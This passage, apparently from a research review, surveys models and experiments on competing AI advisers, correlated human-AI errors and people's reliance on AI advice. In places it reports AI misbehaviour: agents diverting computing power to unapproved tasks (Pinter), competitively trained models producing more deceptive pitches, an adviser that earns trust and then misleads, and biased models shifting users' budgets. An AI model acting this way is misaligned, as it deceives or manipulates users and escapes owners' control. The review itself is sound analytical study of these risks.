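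Collina and colleagues also used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew Research surveys from individual Americans and from nine language models. They sampled 50 people from each of four surveys. The best non-negative mixture of models consistently came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as they added models. These tests measure average error, but the theorems depend on the largest mismatch over all actions and facts, so a good average fit is necessary but not sufficient for the theorems to apply.

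Finally, they computed equilibria for markets of up to six AIs in which the user keeps the best one. Her benefit never fell below the guaranteed level, as the theorem implies, and was usually higher. In most markets, adding a second AI to the first helped her considerably.

One of their invented markets shows how the bidding works. It has three situations, which we can take to be equally likely. In each, an ideal action is worth 0.92 to the user and a safe action is worth 0.78. The first AI prefers the ideal action only in the first situation, the second AI only in the second, and the third AI only in the third. In the other situations, each prefers the safe action to the ideal one. Alone, the first AI recommends the ideal action once and the safe action twice, which gives the user 0.83 on average. The second AI can win the user by recommending the ideal action in both the first and second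 situations, which raises the user's average to 0.87 and increases its own payoff. The third AI then gains by recommending the ideal action in all three, which gives the user the full 0.92. None of the AIs would have offered this without rivals.

### Biases that all providers share

If every AI has the same extra preference, every weighted average of their preferences contains it. Suppose that 60% of Erin's patients need a drug and the rest would recover without one. X and Y now work equally well, so she splits her prescriptions evenly between them. A right decision is still worth 1 to everyone, but each company now also gets 3 from each sale of its own drug, an average of 1.5 per prescription. Each company gets 2.1 per patient if she prescribes to everyone and 1.9 if she treats only those who need a drug. Neither gains from having its AI tell her who would recover anyway, so she may keep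 treating everyone and be right 60% of the time.

More companies would help in this case. With four equally good drugs from four companies, each company makes only a quarter of the sales and would gain slightly from the truth. But adding companies doesn't reduce a bias that all the AIs pick up from similar training data. If the AIs' departures from the user's goal have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the typical departure of a plain average of any number of AIs is still at least 71% as large as a single AI's.

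There is good evidence that different AI models lean the same way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. All three models leaned towards individualism overall. The lean was more than twice the average for Nigeria, where it was strongest, and reversed only for Japan. A Nigerian user who wanted advice closer to her country's typical values could not get it by averaging the three models, because they all lean the other way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models lean the same way across topics, and that models in the same family agree more than models from different providers. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that models' ratings of classroom teaching agreed more with one another than with those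 of human experts.

Other leanings differ between models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, even after the same training on the same preference data. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found gender bias in many models, but the bias differed greatly between them. Mixing models from different families therefore probably removes some biases and leaves others, and users have no simple way to tell which.

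A model also may not have one stable set of preferences to include in the average. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences shift substantially with the setting in which a company deploys them. A mixture of models that matches a user's preferences in one setting may therefore not match them in another.

These studies measure what models say, but the theorems are about what companies want when they decide how their models behave. If all models share a cultural lean that no company chose, a company that could profit by removing it has a reason to try. If the lean suits every company, as overprescribing does in Erin's case, competition gives none of them a reason to remove it.

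### Collusion

A Nash equilibrium means only that no company can gain by changing its behavior alone, so companies might still agree to hide information. But if the weighted average matches the user's goal exactly, the truth gives the companies the highest possible weighted total, so no agreement to hide it can benefit every company that counts in the average unless they pay one another.

Payments between the companies remove this protection. Suppose that in Erin's first case, where X works for 30% of patients, company X has four times as much money at stake as before. The condition still holds, with a smaller weight on X's AI. Company X now gains 1.2 more per patient by misleading Erin than by telling her the truth, and company Y loses 0.9 by staying silent. If company X pays company Y 1.0 to stay silent, both companies are better off and 70% of Erin's prescriptions are right. The theorems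 therefore rely on something outside the model, such as competition law, to prevent these deals.

### Whether users can judge the AIs

In these models, companies compete to give the user what actually benefits her because she can recognize it. Real users may instead reward whatever sounds best. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models learned from simulated audiences how to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o, became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

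Most of the changes were small. The share of one model's sales pitches that misdescribed the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6% after the training that also taught it to predict the audience's reasoning. Real people still preferred its new pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. False claims in the other model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after the same kind of training, while they fell in the first model's posts. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the audiences judged how appealing the text was, not how much it would benefit them. They suggest that competition improves advice mainly when users see the results of following it, as Erin does when she sees whether her patients recover.

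Users also have little reason to avoid an AI whose harm falls mostly on other people. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing power to tasks that the owners never approved. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing power more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss to everyone, and this weakens the deterrent because the risk reduces the return to approved work more than it reduces the agent's reward from diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates, which are a rough guide at best, implied little diversion for now.

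Companies may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues (2024) proved that finding one persuader's best response to the others is NP-hard in general. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their model fits AIs with fixed behaviour. If AIs increasingly remember users and change over time, companies can no longer commit to a rule, and the less favourable results on cheap talk may apply.

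### Many users with different goals

The theorems so far apply to one user, or to many users with the same goal. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), covers users with different goals. If companies can give each user a different AI, and a version of the averaging condition holds for each user separately, competition protects every user. This protection is measured against an aligned AI that has only the information all the relevant companies share, so users aren't guaranteed to learn something that only one company knows.

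If each company must offer everyone the same AI, all users can end up with nothing useful. In the paper's example, two users both want to know the right answer to a question, but each can also give up for a small payoff. The first company wants the first user to find the answer, but cares twice as much that the second user gives up. The second company has the opposite preferences. A company gets 1/3 if it tells both users the truth and 2/3 if it stays silent, so both companies stay silent. With personalised AIs, the first company would inform the first user and the second company would inform the second.

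A common AI can still work under a stricter condition, which is that some companies' goals are mixtures of the users' goals and these companies together give every user some weight. Even then, one new user with unusual goals can destroy the guarantee for everyone else, which can't happen with personalised AIs.

When the users in the survey data were demographic groups, mixtures of models again matched people better as the number of models grew. But the error for the hardest groups to match was generally 5–20% above the average, so competition among those models would give these groups the weakest guarantee. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match.

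## Measurements of whether people and AI make different mistakes

An AI can correct a person's mistakes only when it doesn't make the same ones. The shortlist proofs assume that the person's and the algorithm's errors are independent. In the three-item example, half of the gain from an aligned algorithm would disappear if its noisy ranking matched the person's half the time and was independent of it otherwise. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the mistakes of people and AI models overlap.

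### How error correlation limits the gain

Suppose Farah and a map app both estimate how long a drive will take. Neither is too high or too low on average, and each has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 minutes. The correlation r between their errors is 1 if they always err together and 0 if the errors are unrelated. It is negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. If Farah averages the two estimates, the share of the error variance that remains is

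(1 + r) / 2

When r is 0, half the variance remains and her typical error falls to 7.1 minutes. When r is 0.6, 80% of the variance remains and her typical error is 8.9 minutes. When r is 1, the app doesn't reduce her error.

Now suppose Farah is the better judge, with a typical error of 6 minutes against the app's 10. Write h for her typical error and a for the app's. The best weight on the app's estimate is then

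(h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2r·h·a)

The best weight for the app is positive only if r is below h/a, which is 0.6 here. With r at 0.3, the best weight is 18%, and it reduces her typical error from 6 minutes to 5.7. A plain average would give a typical error of 6.6 minutes, which is worse than ignoring the app.

When r is 0.8, the best weight is −30%, so if the app's figure is ten minutes above hers, she should lower her estimate by three. The app tends to err in the same direction as she does, but by more, so a higher figure from the app suggests that both are too high. This again reduces her typical error to 5.7 minutes, but she has to know r and both typical errors. If she wrongly believes that r is 0.3, she moves her estimate in the wrong direction.

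### Errors in forecasts

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out what someone can safely do without knowing how accurate the AI is. For example, a scientist can easily ask an AI to predict the results of hundreds of experiments and compare its predictions with her own, but she has to run the experiments to learn which predictions are right.

They prove that a small weight on the AI is certain to help if its predictions track the truth at least slightly and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the person must also be sure that the AI is accurate enough compared with her. When each estimate is the truth plus noise, this condition is the same as Farah's: r must be below h/a, even in the worst case she can't rule out. The guaranteed gain grows with the square of the margin by which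 r is below h/a, so it is tiny near the limit. In a simulation with r at 0.8, the AI began to help visibly only when the person's typical error was larger than the AI's, although the condition is met once her error exceeds 80% of the AI's.

Byun and Wilder then measured r on two sets of predictions. One came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events and data series, and included 181 questions that human forecasters had answered. The other covered the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. GPT-5 answered the forecasting questions, and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the experimental results. Byun and Wilder also tried instructions meant to make the models err differently from people. The table gives r for most of these instructions.

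| Instruction to the model | Forecasting questions | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Make a forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Guess people's error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Go against typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Reason differently from your own first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from a person's explanation | 0.985 | – |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | – |

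Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task that they tried, only one produced a negative correlation.

The figure of 0.963 is weak evidence of shared mistaken beliefs. When forecasts are probabilities and the outcome is yes or no, much of the error comes from the outcome itself, which nobody could foresee. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people each toss a separate coin to choose between answering 40% and 60%. They share no information or mistaken beliefs, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.96. The high correlation does correctly imply that averaging their answers gains little.

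The human forecasts had an oddly high mean squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give an error of 0.25, and practised forecasters should not do worse than that. One possible explanation is that the data match forecasts to outcomes incorrectly. Rescaling the human forecasts to fit the outcomes reduced the error to 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts did not change it.

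The survey experiments are better evidence. Adding the model's predictions to people's rescaled ones reduced the squared error by about 3%. The gain was small partly because the people were much more accurate than the model. When the model was told to give an "unreasonable prediction" opposite to what typical forecasters would say, its own squared error rose by 23%, but the combined error fell to 6% below that of people alone. As with the misaligned shortlist, an AI that was worse by itself was more useful in combination with people. But this was the only success in 12 attempts, and it was measured on only 43 experiments, so it may be partly due to luck.

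A person also can't assume that a weight that works on one topic will work on another. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, a combination fitted to the other topics had about six times the squared error of one fitted to immigration. For experiments on how the framing of an issue affects opinion, fitting to the other topics instead made almost no difference.

### Right and wrong answers

Shi and colleagues measured errors on questions with a right answer, such as whether an AI assistant was lying in a conversation or whether a household robot's plan was dangerous. They compared the most common answer among three people working without AI help with the answers of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The correlation between errors, which reflects how often two parties are wrong on the same questions, was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models.

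If two parties are each right with probability p, the share of questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong is

p(1 − p)(1 − r)

The most that anyone could gain by choosing between a model's answers and a second party's is the share of questions that the model gets wrong and the second party gets right. When both are 64% accurate, this share is 13.6% if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.41, as it is for people and a model, and 9.2% if r is 0.60, as it is for two models. People are therefore a more useful check on a model than an equally accurate second model is. In the data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, accuracy could have reached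 87%.

Shi and colleagues found it very difficult to choose correctly between a person's answer and a model's. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing, each with several rules for choosing. Even when they counted only the rule that did best on the test questions, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model alone. Confidence was too weak a guide. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time and Gemini 68%. Agreement among the three people indicated the right answer 64% of the time.

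The ceiling of 78% also depends on the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected two candidate tasks because the model scored about 96% on them. People can add little where a model is almost always right. Among the tasks they kept, people corrected the model relatively often on questions about deception, while the model corrected people relatively often on questions about bias and fairness.

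The two studies' results are compatible because the researchers used different baselines. Byun and Wilder compare r with zero, because above zero a person can't count on a gain unless she knows enough about the AI's accuracy. Shi and colleagues compare r with the correlation between two models. Their r of 0.41 is lower than the 0.60 between two models but still positive, so a person can be the best available second opinion even though consulting her isn't guaranteed to help.

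The figures also measure different kinds of error. Byun and Wilder's 0.963 depends on how far a forecast misses and in which direction, while Shi and colleagues' 0.41 depends only on whether an answer is right, so the two are not on the same scale. A positive correlation also limits averaging and choosing between answers in different ways. Averaging always mixes the better estimate with the worse one. Someone who can tell which answer is right gains whenever the party that is more accurate overall is wrong and the other is right, which can happen often even when the correlation is well above zero.

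### Why different errors don't guarantee a gain

Combining two parties' judgments can produce less accurate decisions than either party makes alone, even if they never err on the same case. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) study calibrated parties, meaning that events they give a 60% probability happen 60% of the time. They prove that if a fixed rule for turning the parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision is never less accurate than the least accurate party, it essentially always follows the same party. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident party can therefore all do worse than the least accurate party.

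In an example built from their proof, a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient has an infection. The rule is to treat the patient if the average of the two estimates is at least 50%.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Infected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | No |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | No |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | No |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | No |

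The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor says 60% for five patients, three of whom are infected, and 30% for ten, three of whom are infected. The same is true of the AI. Each alone is right for 19 of the 24 patients, and they are never wrong about the same patient, so their errors have a correlation of −0.26. Yet the average of their estimates is always below 50%, so the rule leaves everyone untreated and is right for only 18 patients.

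The averaged estimates are closer to the truth than either party's own, with a mean squared error of 0.10 against 0.14. Peng and colleagues note that, by this measure, averaging can never do worse than the less accurate party. But it can still push an estimate to the wrong side of a cut-off, in which case a more accurate estimate leads to a worse decision.

Someone who had seen these patients' records could get all 24 right by treating exactly those with one estimate of 60% and the other of 30%. But you can't infer that pattern from calibration alone, because in another group, every patient with those two estimates could be healthy while the doctor and the AI were both still calibrated.

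The theorem leaves one exception, which is that following a calibrated party is always safe when that party is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the party may be right far less than 95% of the time in cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other overrule only obvious errors, much as automated systems do with line calls in tennis.

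Otherwise, a guarantee needs either independent errors or data on how both parties' predictions relate to the outcomes. Donahue and colleagues' shortlist proof relies on independent errors. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules to data on predictions and outcomes but gained nothing on average, so such data may be necessary but not sufficient.

### Training AI to make different mistakes

A designer can also use such data earlier, to train an AI for the cases that people get wrong. Amin and colleagues tested their agreeing and correcting models on images of five everyday objects, which people find easy, and five breeds of dog, which they find hard. On their own, the simulated users, based on 4,644 labels from real people, were right 65.1% of the time.

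| Type of AI | AI alone | Simulated user with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with the user | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct the user | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Switches between the last two | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The correcting model is less accurate than the user, but together they do better than either alone because the model is good at the images she is unsure about. With the agreeing model, she does worse than she does without help. She does best with the switching system, but the system would do even better alone because she sometimes overrules it when it is right.

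The system switches to whichever of its two models is more confident. This is a fixed rule of the kind that Peng and colleagues warn about, but it works here because training prepared the two models for different images. Amin and colleagues also stopped training each model once it reached about human accuracy, to leave the user more to contribute than she would have with stronger models.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that acts without review once the user hands it a task. The user knows some things about each task and the AI knows others, and she hands over the kinds of task she expects the AI to do better than she would.

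One of their examples can be read as a shopping agent that has to set a maximum price. The user makes four equally common kinds of purchase, which the agent can't tell apart. The agent can see which of four equally likely states the market is in, but the user can't. For one kind of purchase, the right maximum is always $40. For the other three, it is $40 in one state and either $0 or $8 in each of the others.

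An agent trained on all four kinds of purchase compromises by offering $10 to $14 in the three cheaper market states, which is too much for most purchases and far too little for the $40 kind. But the user already knows the right price for the $40 kind and never delegates those purchases to the agent. If the designer leaves them out of the training data, the agent's offers in the cheaper states fall to between $0 and about $5.

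| Agent | Typical error alone | Typical error with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all purchases | $14.2 | $7.4 |
| Trained on the purchases she hands over | $16.4 | $2.3 |

The user's typical error without an agent is $14.3. By itself, the second agent is worse than both the first agent and the user, but it fails only on purchases it never has to make.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best agent of this kind is NP-hard in general, because it requires finding the best set of tasks for the user to keep. They give fast methods for some cases, such as when the right action is the sum of two independent parts, one visible to the user and the other to the AI. A designer can also release an agent, retrain it on the tasks that users hand over, and repeat. This process always converges, but not always to the best agent. In simulations with simple tasks, it usually came close,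 and it came closer when the user and the AI could see more features of each task.

All these measurements and designs assume that the person and the AI want the same thing, so they test whether different mistakes help but not whether different preferences do. The correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, r, can also fail to show that their preferences differ. An adviser who adds the same amount to every figure has the same r as an honest one. If the amount varies from topic to topic for reasons unrelated to the person's errors, r moves closer to zero, and the adviser's bias can be mistaken for useful independence.

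In one extension, Greenwood and colleagues consider a firm whose goal differs from the user's because it wants people to use its agent as often as possible. Suppose two kinds of purchase are equally common. The right maximum price is $0 or $10 for the first kind and $0 or $50 for the second, depending on a market state that only the agent can see. Without help, the user offers $5 and $25, and her typical error is $18.0. The best agent for her offers $0 or $50. She uses it only for the second kind of purchase, and her typical error falls to $3.5. An agent that offers $0 or $17 is slightly better than she is at both kinds, so she uses it for everything, and her typical error is $16.9. A firm that earns money each time she uses its agent would choose the second agent, even though her typical error is nearly five times as large as with the first.

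## Experiments with people who decide with AI help

An AI that makes different mistakes from a person can correct hers, but only if she makes good use of what it offers. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate these two conditions:

realised gain = value of the AI's information − loss from using it badly

The value of the information is how much a perfect reasoner would gain by adding the AI's signal to what the person already knows. The loss measures how far the person's actual decision is from the perfect reasoner's; for squared errors, it is the average squared distance between the two. If the loss exceeds the value, the person would do better without the AI.

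### Why informative advice can do harm

How useful an AI's information is to someone depends on what she already knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both mean an 83% chance. The AI may therefore be almost useless alone but very useful to the doctor. An AI that only repeats what an expert sees in an X-ray may help a novice, but it adds almost nothing for the expert.

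Overlap also makes it easier to use the AI badly. People often treat two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose Farah estimates the length of a drive by averaging 12 equally good clues, and her typical error is 10 minutes. A map app averages its own clues, three-quarters of which Farah has already used. She weights the two estimates by their number of clues, so she counts the shared ones twice.

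| Clues the app uses | App alone | Farah with the app, perfect use | Farah with the app, counting twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3 shared) | 17.3 min | 9.6 min | 10.2 min |
| 8 (6 shared) | 12.2 min | 9.3 min | 9.8 min |
| 16 (12 shared) | 8.7 min | 8.7 min | 8.9 min |

The weakest app gives Farah one new clue, but double counting hurts her estimate more than the clue helps it. With the middle app, she does better than she or the app would alone. With the strongest, she does better than she did without it, but she would do better still by simply accepting the app's figure.

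Amin, Bennouna and colleagues find the same sequence when overlap is moderate. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. When it is very high, an assisted person is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same kinds of evidence. In their model, the AI alone therefore eventually does better than a person using it, though people can delay this by learning to use it well.

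The formula assumes that without the AI, a person makes perfect use of what she knows. Real people don't, so an AI can also help by preventing mistakes in how they use information they already have. For example, Alice's map app helps her by removing the route she confuses with the best one, even though it gives her no information about the routes that she couldn't see for herself.

### Shortlists that people cannot override

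The largest of these shortlist experiments used a game about fighting a forest fire. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play it 16,000 times in total. The forest was a grid of 100 squares. On each turn, the player put out the fire on one burning square, and the other fires could then spread to neighbouring squares. The final score was the number of squares that never burned.

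An AI trained on the game rated every burning square, and players could choose only squares with ratings close enough to the highest. Straitouri and colleagues varied how close the ratings had to be, from a setting that allowed every burning square to one that almost always allowed only the top-rated one. At settings in between, players had few squares to choose from when one was rated well above the rest, and more when several had ratings close to the highest.

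With the shortlist at its best setting, players did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure roughly tracks squares lost, so for every 100 squares that unaided people lost, the AI would have lost about 72 and people with the shortlist about 70. Letting the AI play alone would have brought most of the improvement. The further gain of about two squares is notable because the AI was much better at the game than unaided people, and in such cases a person with the final say often makes the result worse. The margin over the AI may be slightly overstated because it comes from the best of dozens of settings.

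The AI used the same map as the players, so a perfect player would have learned nothing from it. The shortlist helped by ruling out bad moves, and players improved on some of the AI's choices. They didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because they could only choose from the list. This supports the idea that a person and an algorithm can correct each other's mistakes through a shortlist. The experiment doesn't test whether people can gain from an AI with different preferences, because the AI and the players had the same goal of saving as much of the forest as possible.

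### Lists that people can ignore

A list can also influence people who are free to reject it. In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) had 50 people estimate how many shapes of a certain kind appeared in a cluttered picture. Each person did this 20 times. They saw the picture for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had seen a blurrier version then showed them its list of plausible numbers. After another half-second look, they could revise their range, see an updated list and give a final answer.

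Noorani and colleagues used three versions of the AI, which differed in how often they allowed two kinds of failure. The AI could drop the correct number when the person already had it, or fail to add it when the person had missed it.

| Situation | AI's list includes the correct number | AI's list omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Person had the correct number: how often she gave it up | 5.1% | 35.3% |
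| Person had missed it: how often she found it | 35.8% | 6.4% |

The top row comes from the version that was strict about dropping correct numbers, and the bottom row from a more lenient one. So omitting a correct answer hurt about as much as adding a missing one helped, at least in the trials where each happened.

Part of these differences may come from the pictures, because the AI probably dropped the correct number more often on hard pictures, and people may have been less sure of their answers to those same pictures. The 35.3% also probably comes from only about 17 trials, because the strict version was meant to make that failure in only 5% of cases. Comparing the versions is a fairer test, because each person was assigned one at random. People gave up correct answers more often with the version that dropped more of them, and found missed answers more often with the version that added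 more.

An algorithm whose preferences differ from a person's can leave out her best option in the same way. In the shortlist models she then cannot choose it, but participants in this experiment could keep it and did so about two-thirds of the time.

### Too little reliance and too much

Most AI systems in these experiments give a recommendation that people can accept or reject, and people often use it badly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten data sets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether someone would be arrested again.

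The AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with people's first answer in about a third of cases. When the AI was right and people were wrong, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When people were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. In these data, people more often relied on the AI too little than too much.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

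The person and the AI disagree on about 34 of 100 typical cases. The AI is right in 21 of these and the person in 13, which gives the following results.

| How the disagreement ends | Correct answers out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The person keeps her own answer | 13 |
| The person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 21 |
| The AI's answer always wins | 21 |
| Someone always recognises the right answer | 34 |

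People who receive AI advice achieve less than a quarter of the possible gain. The tiebreaker does better because the AI is right in most disagreements, and a new judge is more likely to accept its answer than someone who has already chosen the opposite one. The tiebreaker's advantage is 3.5 percentage points when calculated from these rounded averages, close to the 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues estimated from the full data. The tiebreaker did better than advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

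It was also better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time without help, so a second person's judgment was little better than chance.

The comparison gives the tiebreaker one advantage, because it uses a second person's judgment when the first disagrees with the AI, while advice uses only one person's. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. Berger and colleagues also built these results by recombining existing answers, so nobody has yet seen how people behave when they know they are breaking a tie. The method suits questions of fact, such as whether a mole is cancerous, better than matters of taste, because a stranger can't settle which of two films Alice would enjoy more.

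These results fit an older pattern in which people with AI do no better, on average, than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their later analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, reached a similar conclusion. The newer experiments suggest that the pattern is partly due to how AI systems offer help. In the fire game, people beat an AI that was better than they were alone by choosing from its shortlist, and Berger and colleagues improved on the results of advice without changing the AI or the people.

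*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 average and suggests another cause. Most of the experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. The combination of person and AI tended to do better in experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence for this was tentative. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback and with worse results when they didn't. The papers differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show that feedback caused the differences.

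### Whether people learn to discount bad advice

Experiments that vary the feedback give a clearer answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

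The third experiment, with 420 participants, is the most informative. Some participants were randomly chosen to learn the correct answer after each question. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often it talked people out of the right answer.

| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
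|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People learned to discount an AI that was always wrong only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, showed the same contrast on questions where the students were unsure. With feedback, the AI changed their answers 95% of the time if it had always been right and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

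On questions with two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because a person who knows the adviser is always wrong can choose the opposite. The advice could have given people a perfect score, so every wrong answer came from using it badly. People can avoid these errors only if they know the adviser's record, which chatbot users often cannot learn.

Feedback can also lead people to trust an AI too much. An AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded two-thirds of people to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An adviser with its own goal could exploit this by giving good advice when it has little at stake and misleading people when it has more to gain. The experiments show that people would be vulnerable to this strategy, though they didn't study an AI that chose it for itself.

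Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, 263 participants took advice from either an AI or another person, who might be arguing for an answer they had thought was wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, they agreed with the AI 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. For human advisers, the difference was only six percentage points, which could be chance.

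Jones and colleagues found that people relied too much on AI advice, while Berger and colleagues found that they relied on it too little. The form of the advice probably explains part of the difference. Much of the advice in Berger and colleagues' data was a label or a probability, while Jones and colleagues instructed an AI to argue its case. In the third experiment, conversations changed people's minds 42% of the time, compared with 17% for one-line hints. People were also more likely to change their answer when they had been unsure of it.

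### Advice from an AI with other preferences

Participants in the first experiment noticed that the constantly wrong AI was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated innocent error at 5.7 as an explanation and instructions to mislead at 5.9. Users, like researchers, therefore find it hard to tell an AI's mistakes from a difference in goals.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's political lean affects the decisions people make with it. They assigned 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, without telling them about its lean. Participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the AI and then made a final decision.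 The table shows how their budgets changed, in percentage points, when the AI leaned away from their own party.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative AI | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal AI | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Participants in both groups moved about eight percentage points of the budget towards the AI's priorities. Across both parties and all four services, 12 of the 16 comparisons between a biased version and the neutral one were statistically significant. The versions used similar persuasion techniques but stressed different considerations. For instance, the conservative version's messages had more about security. This resembles giving someone a shortlist of reasons, which can influence their decision without stating anything false.

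In a second task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as a law on the wildlife trade. The conservative AI lowered support among members of both parties for causes that liberals usually favour. The liberal AI didn't raise support more than the neutral one did, possibly because the neutral one had already raised it.

About 54% of the people who used a biased AI recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it reduced its effect. In the economic models, someone who knows an adviser's bias can correct for it or at least take it into account. These participants may not have known how large the bias was, or may have found the AI's reasons convincing anyway. The result is uncertain because the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the people who noticed the bias may have differed from the others in other ways.

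Fisher and colleagues also didn't measure whether the final budgets suited the participants better or worse. A Democrat who gave more to veterans may have heard a good argument that she hadn't considered. But the experiment assigned the AIs at random, so the groups of Democrats who used them were similar. These groups still ended up with different budgets, which can't all have been the best ones for them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a preference gap changes people's decisions, but weaker evidence that it harms them.

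People don't always avoid advisers who disagree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled out a questionnaire about their values and then saw eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers commented on each dilemma, and participants chose which adviser they would rather ask.

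| Adviser recommends | Reasons appeal to | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The option that fits her values | Her values | 31% |
| The option that fits her values | A competing value | 29% |
| The other option | Her values | 40% |

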